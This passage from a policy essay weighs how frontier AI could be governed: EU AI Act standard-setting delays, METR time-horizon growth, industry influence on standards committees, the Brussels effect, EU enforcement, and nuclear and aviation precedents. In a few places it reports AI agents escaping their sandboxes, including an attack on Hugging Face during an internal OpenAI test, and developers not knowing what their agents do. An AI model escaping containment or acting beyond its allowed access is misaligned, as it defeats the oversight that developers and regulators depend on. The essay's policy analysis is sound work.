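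The postponement shows that slow drafting can delay a law that relies on a committee for its detail, a problem that critics of outdated standards tend to overlook. People who apply for jobs through AI systems will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. The duties for frontier models, which rely on the Code instead, started on time in August 2025.

The Omnibus also creates more drafting work. A new paragraph in Article 40, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires the Commission to request "without undue delay" standards that let manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the EU's product laws together. JTC 21 would probably have to help write them before finishing the first set.

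### How far models advance during a procedure

The best-known measure of how quickly AI models improve comes from METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have been timed doing. It then estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5.

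METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. Other recent estimates fall in between. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires 80 per cent success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts it at roughly four months.

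If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a procedure of *m* months it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d). For an 18-month procedure and a four-month doubling time, that is

2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23.

| Length of procedure | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months, as for the EU Code | 5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 6-fold |
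| 36 months | 512-fold | 35-fold |

Suppose a committee starts work when the best model can handle one-hour tasks. At the faster rate, the best model will handle tasks of 23 hours, or about three working days, when an 18-month procedure ends. After 36 months, it will handle tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of a person's work. At the slower rate, it will handle six-hour tasks after 18 months and 35-hour tasks, which take nearly a working week, after 36 months.

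The 512-fold figure is the least reliable, because it assumes that a trend observed over a couple of years will continue for three more. METR can't confirm that the trend held even through 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes results above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours" that spring. In March METR also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

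The measure is also limited because it requires a model to succeed only half the time, and success on well-defined software tasks may not carry over to messier work. A longer horizon does not necessarily make a model more dangerous, since some harmful tasks are short.

METR is a small organisation that can change its tests without a ballot, yet models still became too capable for them. This also slightly weakens the case against formal committees, because a fixed set of tests goes out of date whoever maintains it, although a faster procedure would help.

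### Rules that age and rules that last

A test written into a formal standard could become unreliable while the standard still requires it. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, in August 2024, and developers soon used it to compare their models. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI said that the test no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. Some of the test's problems had also been in the training data of leading models.

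OpenAI abandoned the benchmark eighteen months after its release. If an ISO committee had started writing the benchmark into a standard on the day it came out, and had kept to ISO's shortest timetable, it would have published the standard that same month. A developer could then have met the standard with a score that meant very little.

Numerical thresholds inherit the problems of the tests they depend on, and their meaning can change even when the tests are sound. The invented rule from earlier lets a model leave its sandbox in no more than one of 10,000 test runs. Suppose a model just meets that limit. If runs become 23 times as long and its chance of escaping in any given hour stays the same, it will escape in about 23 of every 10,000 runs, breaking the rule without having become less reliable. The committee would then have to decide whether it had meant the limit to apply per run or per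 hour, and put the new wording through another ballot.

A threshold lasts longer if it describes the harm itself. For example, "gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon" will still describe something dangerous in ten years. But the test for whether a model has crossed that threshold will need to be replaced regularly.

Reporting rules hardly depend on what models can do. A duty to report a sandbox escape within 72 hours applies equally to an agent that works for an hour and one that works for a month. A duty to re-evaluate a model can also keep up with progress if it specifies an interval or a triggering event rather than a particular test. At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon grows 2.8-fold between the six-monthly updates that the EU Code requires. Six months may therefore be too long, but a regulator could shorten the interval without rewriting anything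 else.

Standards for managing security fall between the two. Companies will always need to control access to a model's parameters, keep logs and practise their response to a theft, but the attackers they plan for will change. Under the Code, they prepare for about ten skilled outsiders with a million euros. Better models could soon let two people do the same damage for less.

ISO/IEC 42001 is good evidence for defenders of formal standard-setting. SC 42 approved the project two years before ChatGPT came out, yet OpenAI still thought the certificate worth having in 2026. But management standards last partly because they leave so much out. According to DIN, the draft EN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Such a requirement won't become outdated, but it also won't stop a provider from setting a lax level. Keeping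 formal bodies on the "trailing edge", as Roberts and Ziosi advise, means accepting this trade-off and relying on someone else to supply the tests and risk levels quickly.

### Faster routes

The mildest remedy for slow standard-setting is ISO's technical specification, the format used for Singapore's project on testing generative AI. It skips the wider national ballot, and ISO normally reviews it after three years instead of five. But the committee still has to write the text, which usually takes longer than the voting. National bodies outside the committee also lose their vote, and because ISO allows competing specifications on the same subject, a developer might have to choose between two test methods. In Europe, a technical specification cannot bring a presumption of conformity, because only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard.

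Fast-track procedures save more time because an outside organisation has already written the text. Roberts and Ziosi still consider them too slow for AI, and too easy to capture. The dispute over Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, supports both objections. The industry association Ecma submitted the format for fast-track approval in December 2006. The text ran to about 6,000 pages, the first ballot failed, and critics accused Microsoft of packing national committees with its business partners. Four countries appealed after the second vote. ISO and the IEC published the standard in November 2008, 23 months after Ecma submitted it. A shorter and less contested text would move faster, but a test that could keep a rival's model off the market would probably be contested.

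NIST offers a compromise with its "zero drafts". It gathers comments from anyone interested, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body, which then follows its usual procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that JTC 21 had a draft of EN 18286 ready for public enquiry in October 2025, and the finished standard appeared nine months later. A committee that received an equally mature draft on its first day might therefore finish in about a year. It would keep its consensus rules and could still produce a standard with full legal effect. But NIST would have chosen the questions and the first answers, and members who disliked them could start again and use up the time saved. Some of the civil society groups that Roberts and Ziosi interviewed also doubted that commenting on a draft gives anyone real influence over the result.

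Another remedy is to put the lasting rules in the standard and the tests in an annex or register that a smaller group can update. ISO does this for country codes. A maintenance agency adds them without a vote by all the national bodies, and South Sudan received its code about a month after independence in 2011. For frontier AI, the standard might require developers to run "the current tests in the register", and safety institutes could replace a test as soon as models had learned it.

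Country codes cause few arguments because the agency follows the UN's list of names. No such list exists for dangerous capabilities, so the register's maintainers would make contested decisions about which dangers count and how hard to look for them. Those decisions would also affect the law wherever a statute referred to the latest version. A developer could fall out of compliance overnight because of a vote it had no part in, though a notice period of, say, 60 days would reduce this problem. Updates would lose most of their speed under European law, because the Commission reviews a standard before citing it and would have to review and cite each new version of the annex. Those steps took three months for EN 18286.

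Codes backed by law have the best record so far. The EU Code took about a quarter of the time that EN 18286 did, and it covers frontier models in far more detail. But its drafters gave up formal consensus, and its signatories have less legal certainty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities have to prove that it broke the law. A company that follows the Code does not get this protection. In the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council said that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to approve them through a binding act. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission and the member states' AI Board have found adequate.

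That may be enough for a developer with a good legal department and a cooperative relationship with the AI Office. A developer that wants the stronger protection will have to wait for a harmonised standard on general-purpose models. If the Commission requested one in January 2027, and the work took the same 41 months as EN 18286, the presumption of conformity would become available in June 2030.

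## Who gets to write the text

A harmonised standard on general-purpose models would need people who can attend drafting meetings for about three years. Campaigners against corporate lobbying expect most of these people to come from large technology companies. Some Western officials and engineers worry more about the ITU, where every government has one vote and Chinese organisations propose many of the texts. Cohere's chief executive has called the developers' own plans a cartel. Each group suspects that somebody has captured the venue another group prefers. The evidence for these suspicions is uneven, and one of the most striking figures comes from a single interview.

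### Company staff on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to it and added others their colleagues had named online. Its study, *Bias baked in* (2025), covers 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9 per cent, from civil society. More than half of the company staff worked for European firms, but most of those firms had one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

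The study missed many members. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), more than 200 experts had registered by then. Suppose the true number was 200, which leaves 57 people unaccounted for. If none of them worked for a company or consultancy, the business share would be

78 ÷ 200 = 39 per cent,

and if all of them did, it would be

(78 + 57) ÷ 200 = 67.5 per cent.

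Corporate Europe Observatory's study may count too many consultants, because they have a commercial reason to mention committee membership on LinkedIn, though the group sees no reason to expect a bias in who advertises it. The committee has also grown since the study, and Hennessy and Mügge cite a figure of over 1,000 experts.

In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of technical standards. But in February 2026 it told the Ombudswoman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. The results are on a password-protected platform, and the Commission gave neither the exact shares nor the number of respondents.

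Both counts could be right. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample called themselves independent, company staff would fall to 38 per cent and everyone else would be 62 per cent. The dispute therefore depends largely on who the consultants work for, and they do not have to declare their clients. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

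The national committees matter more than JTC 21's headcount, because the national bodies cast the votes. Some of them publish their membership. More than half of the 89 members of Britain's AI committee came from industry, and two came from civil society. In the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 members came from industry. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries voicing similar opinions in a meeting, and said, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from one company defend each other's comments while representing different countries. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described the same tactic in ISO and IEC, though nobody has measured how often it works.

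Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. Heads of delegation must present the position that their national committee has agreed, so they cannot simply vote as their employer wishes. But they have some room in how they present it. An expert on the committee said that one can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object.

Companies have held votes directly in ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes there than the bodies representing all other interests, as Hennessy and Mügge report. Under an EU regulation passed that year, only the national standards bodies can make decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The Commission then left ETSI out of its request for AI standards.

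### Time, money and closed drafts

The ITU wrote in its 2025 governance report that staff of large technology companies "attend up to 80 hours a week" and so have disproportionate influence. It cited Roberts and Ziosi's study, in which one of 50 interviewees contrasted well-paid company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. The remark was probably a vivid description of a real imbalance, but the ITU should not have presented it as a finding, because nobody had recorded anyone's hours.

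The time and money newcomers must spend before they can influence a text are better evidence of the imbalance. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that it takes over 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents. National bodies charge membership fees, and experts usually pay for their own travel. These costs are small for Microsoft, but a patients' group or a ten-person firm may have to choose between attending a committee meeting and doing its ordinary work.

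The EU pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. On average, ANEC, the consumer body, gets 1.37 million euros a year, the trade union confederation ETUC 366,000, the environmental coalition ECOS 833,000 and Small Business Standards 1.65 million. This money has to cover their work on every industry, from toys and lifts to AI. All four have the right to join European committees, but not to vote. They have to ask to join ISO and IEC committees, and some have refused ETUC, ECOS and Small Business Standards, Hennessy and Mügge report. A European standard that begins as an ISO text may therefore reach these groups only after others have settled most of it.

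Outsiders cannot follow the drafting either. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating organisations, and participants need each other's consent to reveal who said what outside the official minutes. Anyone may comment once a draft reaches public enquiry, but by then the committee has usually agreed on the draft's structure. The Commission argues that the court ruling on free access covers only standards it has cited, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the standards bodies' business. The Court has not decided that question, according to the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Even if drafts have commercial value, it is hard to see what a standards body would lose by publishing the names of its experts' employers with the experts' consent.

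Some academics would give the Commission a larger role. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their proposed "twin track", in which the Commission could issue its own specifications after a more open process. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so.

### What the companies won and lost

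Having many representatives on a standards committee doesn't guarantee that an industry gets the result it wants. The best-documented test is the attempt to use ISO/IEC 42001 as Europe's standard for quality management under the AI Act. An expert who sits on both the ISO and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies pushed hard for it. Many of them were already preparing to follow it, which gave them an obvious motive. A Microsoft employee who had edited the ISO text was also the editor of the European project.

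The companies lost the argument. The Commission decided that ISO 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said that the ISO definition would have let a company weigh other people's rights against its own profit. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted and write the rest itself, which led to EN 18286. But the argument delayed the work by more than a year. The expert also said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition before the European committee had to apply it to a law. A public authority that can refuse a text can evidently correct the influence of companies, but only if somebody notices the problem and has time to fix it.

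The Commission reasonably objects to excluding companies because turning a legal duty into a test takes people who have built and broken AI systems, and most of those people work in industry. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own advisers, AI developers could not take part.

As with the developers' planned Authority, the need for expertise justifies including developers in the drafting but not giving them control. Small Business Standards already leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, which includes company engineers. Seven Commission officials are also registered as observers, who advise on the law but do not vote or draft.

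The accusation of corporate capture is weaker for frontier developers on the formal committees. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced developers were largely absent from these committees in 2025, because they had no tradition of taking part and little incentive to learn how. Established suppliers such as Microsoft and IBM filled the seats. Frontier developers had better access to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the drafting, but only the model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Despite this privileged access, they still had to accept outside evaluators and unredacted reports.

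### Votes, blocs and Chinese proposals

At the ITU, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. A large state could use loans or equipment contracts to win votes from smaller ones, as critics fear, but the 2022 election shows that this is not inevitable. After Houlin Zhao of China had led the agency for eight years, member states elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who won 139 of 172 votes against a Russian candidate. The ITU also rarely votes on technical texts, because it tries to approve them by consensus.

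Two sets of Chinese proposals caused most of the alarm. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Human rights lawyers objected that some drafts went beyond technical requirements and described how the authorities might use the technology. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU texts as policy because they lack the staff to write their own.

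The other proposal, "New IP", came from Huawei, two Chinese telephone companies and China's industry ministry in 2019. They wanted the ITU to develop a successor to the internet's basic protocols, which they considered inadequate for future uses such as holographic calls. The Internet Engineering Task Force replied that it could extend the existing protocols as needed. Western governments and internet engineers feared that a new design would give states and network operators more control over what people do online.

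China could not overcome organised opposition to New IP, and ITU members never agreed to begin the work, though parts of the idea later returned under other names. Few other countries had sent anyone to argue against the surveillance proposals, which met much less resistance inside the ITU. Members approved some of them as voluntary Recommendations.

Chinese organisations remain active in the ITU's AI work. Stokel-Walker reports that they lead its new group on embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and its project on benchmarking models. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's security group, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said of his Chinese colleagues, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves".

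Americans hold a similar advantage in SC 42 because their standards body runs the secretariat, which circulates drafts, organises ballots and nominates the chair. The secretariat has to act neutrally, but it knows the timetable and the members better than anyone. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the committee's chair in January 2025, whom the Americans had nominated, was a vice president of Huawei's research arm, so it is difficult to say whether the United States or China had more influence over the post.

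Coordinated voting happens. In 2018 Chinese internet users attacked the computer maker Lenovo for failing to support Huawei's technology in votes on 5G standards two years earlier, and Lenovo's founder publicly insisted that the company had backed Huawei in the vote that mattered. European governments want more coordination too. The EU's 27 members can cast 27 votes in an ISO ballot, against one for the United States, but the Commission complains that they don't yet work together effectively. Hennessy and Mügge cite research that found growing Chinese representation in ISO and IEC, but also studies that found Europeans and North Americans had more influence on information-technology standards. This suggests that each large power objects to coordination mainly when others do it, but it doesn't show that one bloc controls the formal bodies.

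### Who is missing

SC 42 had 51 participating members in November 2025, fewer than a third of the roughly 170 countries that belong to ISO. Membership also does not guarantee influence over the text. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that delegations from richer countries were far larger, and that members from the Global South often abstained because they had not been able to follow the discussions.

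When some members abstain, the votes of the others count for more. ISO leaves abstentions out of the count, and a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If 45 participating members vote and nobody outside the committee does, it takes 12 opponents to block a draft and 34 supporters to pass it. If 15 of those members abstain, it takes only eight opponents to block it and 23 supporters to pass it. Giving Kenya and Germany one vote each therefore treats them equally only if both have the means to form an opinion on the draft.

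The UN venues include more states but have not reliably included anyone else. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics co-signed an open letter about the lack of civil society and academics on the AI for Good commission. She argues that groups working with vulnerable people hear first from those harmed by AI. The Security Council similarly limited who was heard in September, when it chose four outside speakers, three of them heads of companies. According to IPS Journal, the briefing left out AI's effects on work and inequality, although the Council's mandate for peace and security also narrowed the subject. A ministry of labour or a disability group would probably have asked about those effects.

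### Why early and organised participants win

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied who influences private rule-making. They surveyed companies in several countries about ISO and IEC product standards and international accounting standards. A country's economic power explained its influence less well than critics of globalisation might expect. Influence depended more on whether the country's own standards system gave companies early information and represented them with a single position.

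European countries did well at ISO and IEC because each had a single national body that passed information to and from the international level. The United States had hundreds of competing standards organisations, and American firms often learned about a project after others had shaped it. In accounting, by contrast, the United States had one central standard-setter, which dealt with the international board much more effectively than many continental systems could.

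Joining early helps because the first draft sets the scope, the definitions and the order of the argument. Anyone who joins later has to show that each change is worth reopening a compromise. Companies may also have started to build their procedures around the draft, and will resist changes that make them start again. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent years in standards committees, described this advantage: "Those who already have a policy can set the frame."

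Büthe and Mattli's surveys predate modern AI and concentrated on American and European companies, but their explanation fits what has happened since. It accounts for ISO's unchallenged definition of risk and the surveillance texts at the ITU. It also explains how Singapore, with about six million people, came to lead the ISO project on testing generative AI. Singapore had done the work beforehand and arrived with a proposal.

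If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on tests before anyone else does, they will be in a strong position at every other venue, whether or not their Authority gains legal powers. An ISO committee or a ministry that needs a text quickly will be tempted to start from theirs. Governments that want poorer countries or civil society to have influence should therefore pay their representatives to write early drafts, which would give them much more influence than paying for their travel to the final meeting.

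### Four tests

One way to compare the venues is by who may join, who votes, whether outsiders can read the drafts, and who can appeal.

| Venue | Who may join | Who votes | Are drafts public? | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National bodies; individuals through them | National bodies, one vote each | Usually only from the national ballot onwards, often for a fee | National bodies |
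| ITU | Governments; companies and others that pay | Governments, where a vote is needed | Mostly members only; finished texts are free | No separate appeal body; governments can object before approval |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies; the four EU-funded groups take part without a vote | National bodies, weighted by country size | Only at public enquiry | National bodies; after citation, EU governments and the European Parliament can object |
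| EU Code of Practice | Anyone could apply to comment | Nobody; the chairs decided on the text | Yes, at several stages | No appeal against the text; companies could refuse to sign |
| National regulation in a democracy | Citizens, companies and others through consultation | Legislators or officials | Usually, but not the American cyber framework | Affected parties, in court |

None of them does well on all four criteria. National regulators are usually the most open and the easiest to challenge, but foreigners who depend on the result have little say. The Code's drafts were public, but commenters had no vote to use if the chairs ignored them. ISO gives its members a vote and a right to appeal, but an appeal needs support from other members. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against Microsoft's document format in 2008 and failed to get enough support.

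For frontier safety, public drafts and appeals probably matter more than perfectly balanced membership. A committee will always need some people from the few companies that build these models, and counting their seats won't show whether they weakened a test. Anyone who compares the old and new drafts can see that a limit has risen, and an appeal lets their government or organisation challenge the change. Where a test's details would help an attacker, outsiders with security clearance would have to read the drafts on the public's behalf.

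Neither the proposed UN institution nor the developers' planned Authority has published rules on any of the four points. Both could begin by listing everyone who works on a text, with their employers and, for consultants, their clients. JTC 21 has never done this, which is why people still dispute a count taken from LinkedIn.

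## Whether developers and the leading AI states would comply

Even a well-drafted standard has no effect if frontier AI developers ignore it, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Supporters of making European standards the default expect these companies to comply to keep their European customers. Supporters of a UN institution point out that rival powers have accepted international rules for nuclear material and aircraft. Sceptics reply that a developer obeys only a government that can shut it down, which for most frontier models means the US or Chinese government.

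### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford described the Brussels effect in an article in 2012 and expanded it into a book in 2020. It covers foreign governments that copy European rules into their own law as well as companies that apply them everywhere. Bradford argues that companies will spread a rule if five conditions hold:

- the European market is so large that companies would rather comply than leave;
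- the EU has the expertise and the legal power to enforce the rule;
- the EU chooses a stricter rule than other large markets do;
- the rule applies to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers, unlike investment capital;
- one product for every market costs less than a separate European version.

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected both kinds of effect for parts of the law, especially among large American technology companies. Much depends on how early in development a company has to separate the European version from the others. If a rule governs training, a separate version means training a second model, whereas a company can show a required notice in a chat window to Europeans only.

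By this reasoning, the security rules in the EU's Code of Practice should be the most likely to spread beyond the EU. A model's parameters are the same file on a server in Oregon as on one in Dublin, so a company gains little by protecting only the European copy from theft. Evaluations should spread too, but companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office in Brussels, and a Brazilian regulator has no right to see them.

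Release dates are the easiest thing for developers to vary by country. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable. That decision left Europe with fewer models without giving the rest of the world any extra protection.

The size of the market also limits what Europe can demand. A hypothetical developer might have worldwide sales of 50 billion euros a year, including 10 billion in the EU that bring in 2 billion in profit. It would spend 100 million a year on evaluations and audits to keep that profit. But if the EU wanted it to hold back its next model everywhere, at a cost of 5 billion, the developer would do better to leave Europe. A fast-growing company might accept a larger loss for the sake of future profits, but only up to a point. Access to the European market therefore gives the EU considerable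 influence over testing, security and reporting, but little over the pace of development.

### Europe's record so far

Most of the large American developers signed the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, along with the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, contained no large Chinese developer.

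These signatures are weak evidence of compliance, because most of the large signatories already had safety frameworks and the Commission could not punish breaches of the rules on general-purpose models for the first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The hypothetical developer with sales of 50 billion would risk a fine of 1.5 billion, equal to nine months of its European profit. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

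The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not say which developers received the safety questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

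It is somewhat unclear how binding these requests were. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* points out that they were titled "Simple request for information", and under the Act's rules for AI systems a company may decline to answer a simple request. But Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to supply what the Commission asks for, and Mondaq treats the requests as legally binding. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that every company had replied (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*), so nobody has had to settle the point.

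On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed since. Both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, larger fines for failing to report would not solve the problem, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

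The Commission also has few ways to check what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

The Act may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test and the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers contested the law's reach. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.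 That argument would be stronger for a model already on sale in Europe, because the duty to assess its risks would already apply. The same sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, but the Commission has confirmed only that it sent questions and is assessing the replies.

Formal proceedings could also provoke the United States. Soares reports that when the European Commission announced an 890 million euro fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The fine suggests that such threats do not always stop the Commission. The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress in November has encouraged European officials to try again for a global agreement, but Trump still controls most of the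 means of retaliation.

The prospect of European enforcement has led companies to sign the Code, report incidents and answer questions, but it has not yet led any developer to publicly withdraw a frontier model or delay one worldwide. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years", and four months have passed without a fine.

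### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, but much of its present authority comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and to let the agency inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. For each site they then calculate

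opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock = material unaccounted for.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency look for losses of nuclear material close to a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

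Even plutonium is hard to account for exactly. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and the measurements have an uncertainty of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the accounts alone and also need seals and cameras.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has missed secret weapons programmes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, its inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared while Iraq developed weapons elsewhere. The agency responded in 1997 with a protocol giving inspectors wider access, which states may choose to accept. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to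 25 by the 1970s. Inspections only partly explain this, because several countries gave up the idea of a bomb under American protection.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI depends on scarce and expensive equipment, which makes it easier to monitor. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An inspector can find a large data centre, count its chips and estimate how much training they could do.

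It is much harder to say how dangerous the resulting model is. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for a treaty to apply anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP of training computation, a ten-thousand-fold range. Test results are also open to dispute. A model that fails a test of biology questions probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but a model that passes may still be of little use to a novice. One researcher they cite, Righetti, would therefore run controlled trials with non-experts and restrict a model if the trials showed real danger. Two others, Miotti and Wasil, would make developers prove that their models are safe, though Scholefield and colleagues accept that evaluations cannot yet provide such proof. An inspector and a government might therefore agree on how a company trained its model but disagree on whether to let the company release it.

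The nuclear precedent is also least useful for the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites that these states offer. Most of its inspections check that other countries have not acquired a bomb, whereas an AI agency would have to begin with the two leading powers. Accascina treats 1953 to 1957 as the period that shaped the nuclear system, but compulsory inspection of whole national industries came 13 years later, and the leading powers exempted themselves from it.

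### The aviation precedent

OpenAI cites the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a model. ICAO sets standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944, but it cannot ground an aircraft. A state whose rules differ from a standard notifies ICAO by "filing a difference". Under Article 33, states must recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crews if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum. If those requirements fall short, other states may refuse to let the aircraft in.

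ICAO audits how well each government supervises its airlines, but national authorities impose the penalties. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a foreign regulator falls short of ICAO standards, airlines from that country can't open new routes to the United States. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015. Mexico's downgrade lasted from May 2021 to September 2023, and Thailand's from December 2015 to April 2025. These governments had a strong reason to hire inspectors and rewrite their rules, because their airlines were losing business.

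The system can also work against the country that builds the aircraft. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model two days before the United States did, although American regulators had certified it as safe.

Governments could adapt this method to AI services that companies run on their own computers. Each government could accept foreign safety tests only from institutes that meet an agreed standard, and block services from countries without such an institute. A country such as Kenya would not need to test every model itself, and it could stop accepting tests from a foreign institute that proved too lenient.

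But a government can keep an airliner out by closing its runways, whereas anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model. Closing a market also gives less protection against AI than against unsafe aircraft. If Canada bans a careless airline, that airline's planes won't crash there, but AI agents that escape from a banned developer could still reach Canadian computers.

Filing a difference would also be less useful for the most serious risks. A pilot who knows that a country uses an unusual landing procedure can prepare for it. If a government announced that its developers did not have to test whether their models could help people develop biological weapons, other countries would know about the danger but could do little to avoid it.

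### Chips as the reward for compliance

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Belfield (2024), describes in detail how an international agency could be given some leverage. It combines IAEA-style inspections with a condition of entry like aviation's, except that compliance gives access to advanced chips instead of landing rights.

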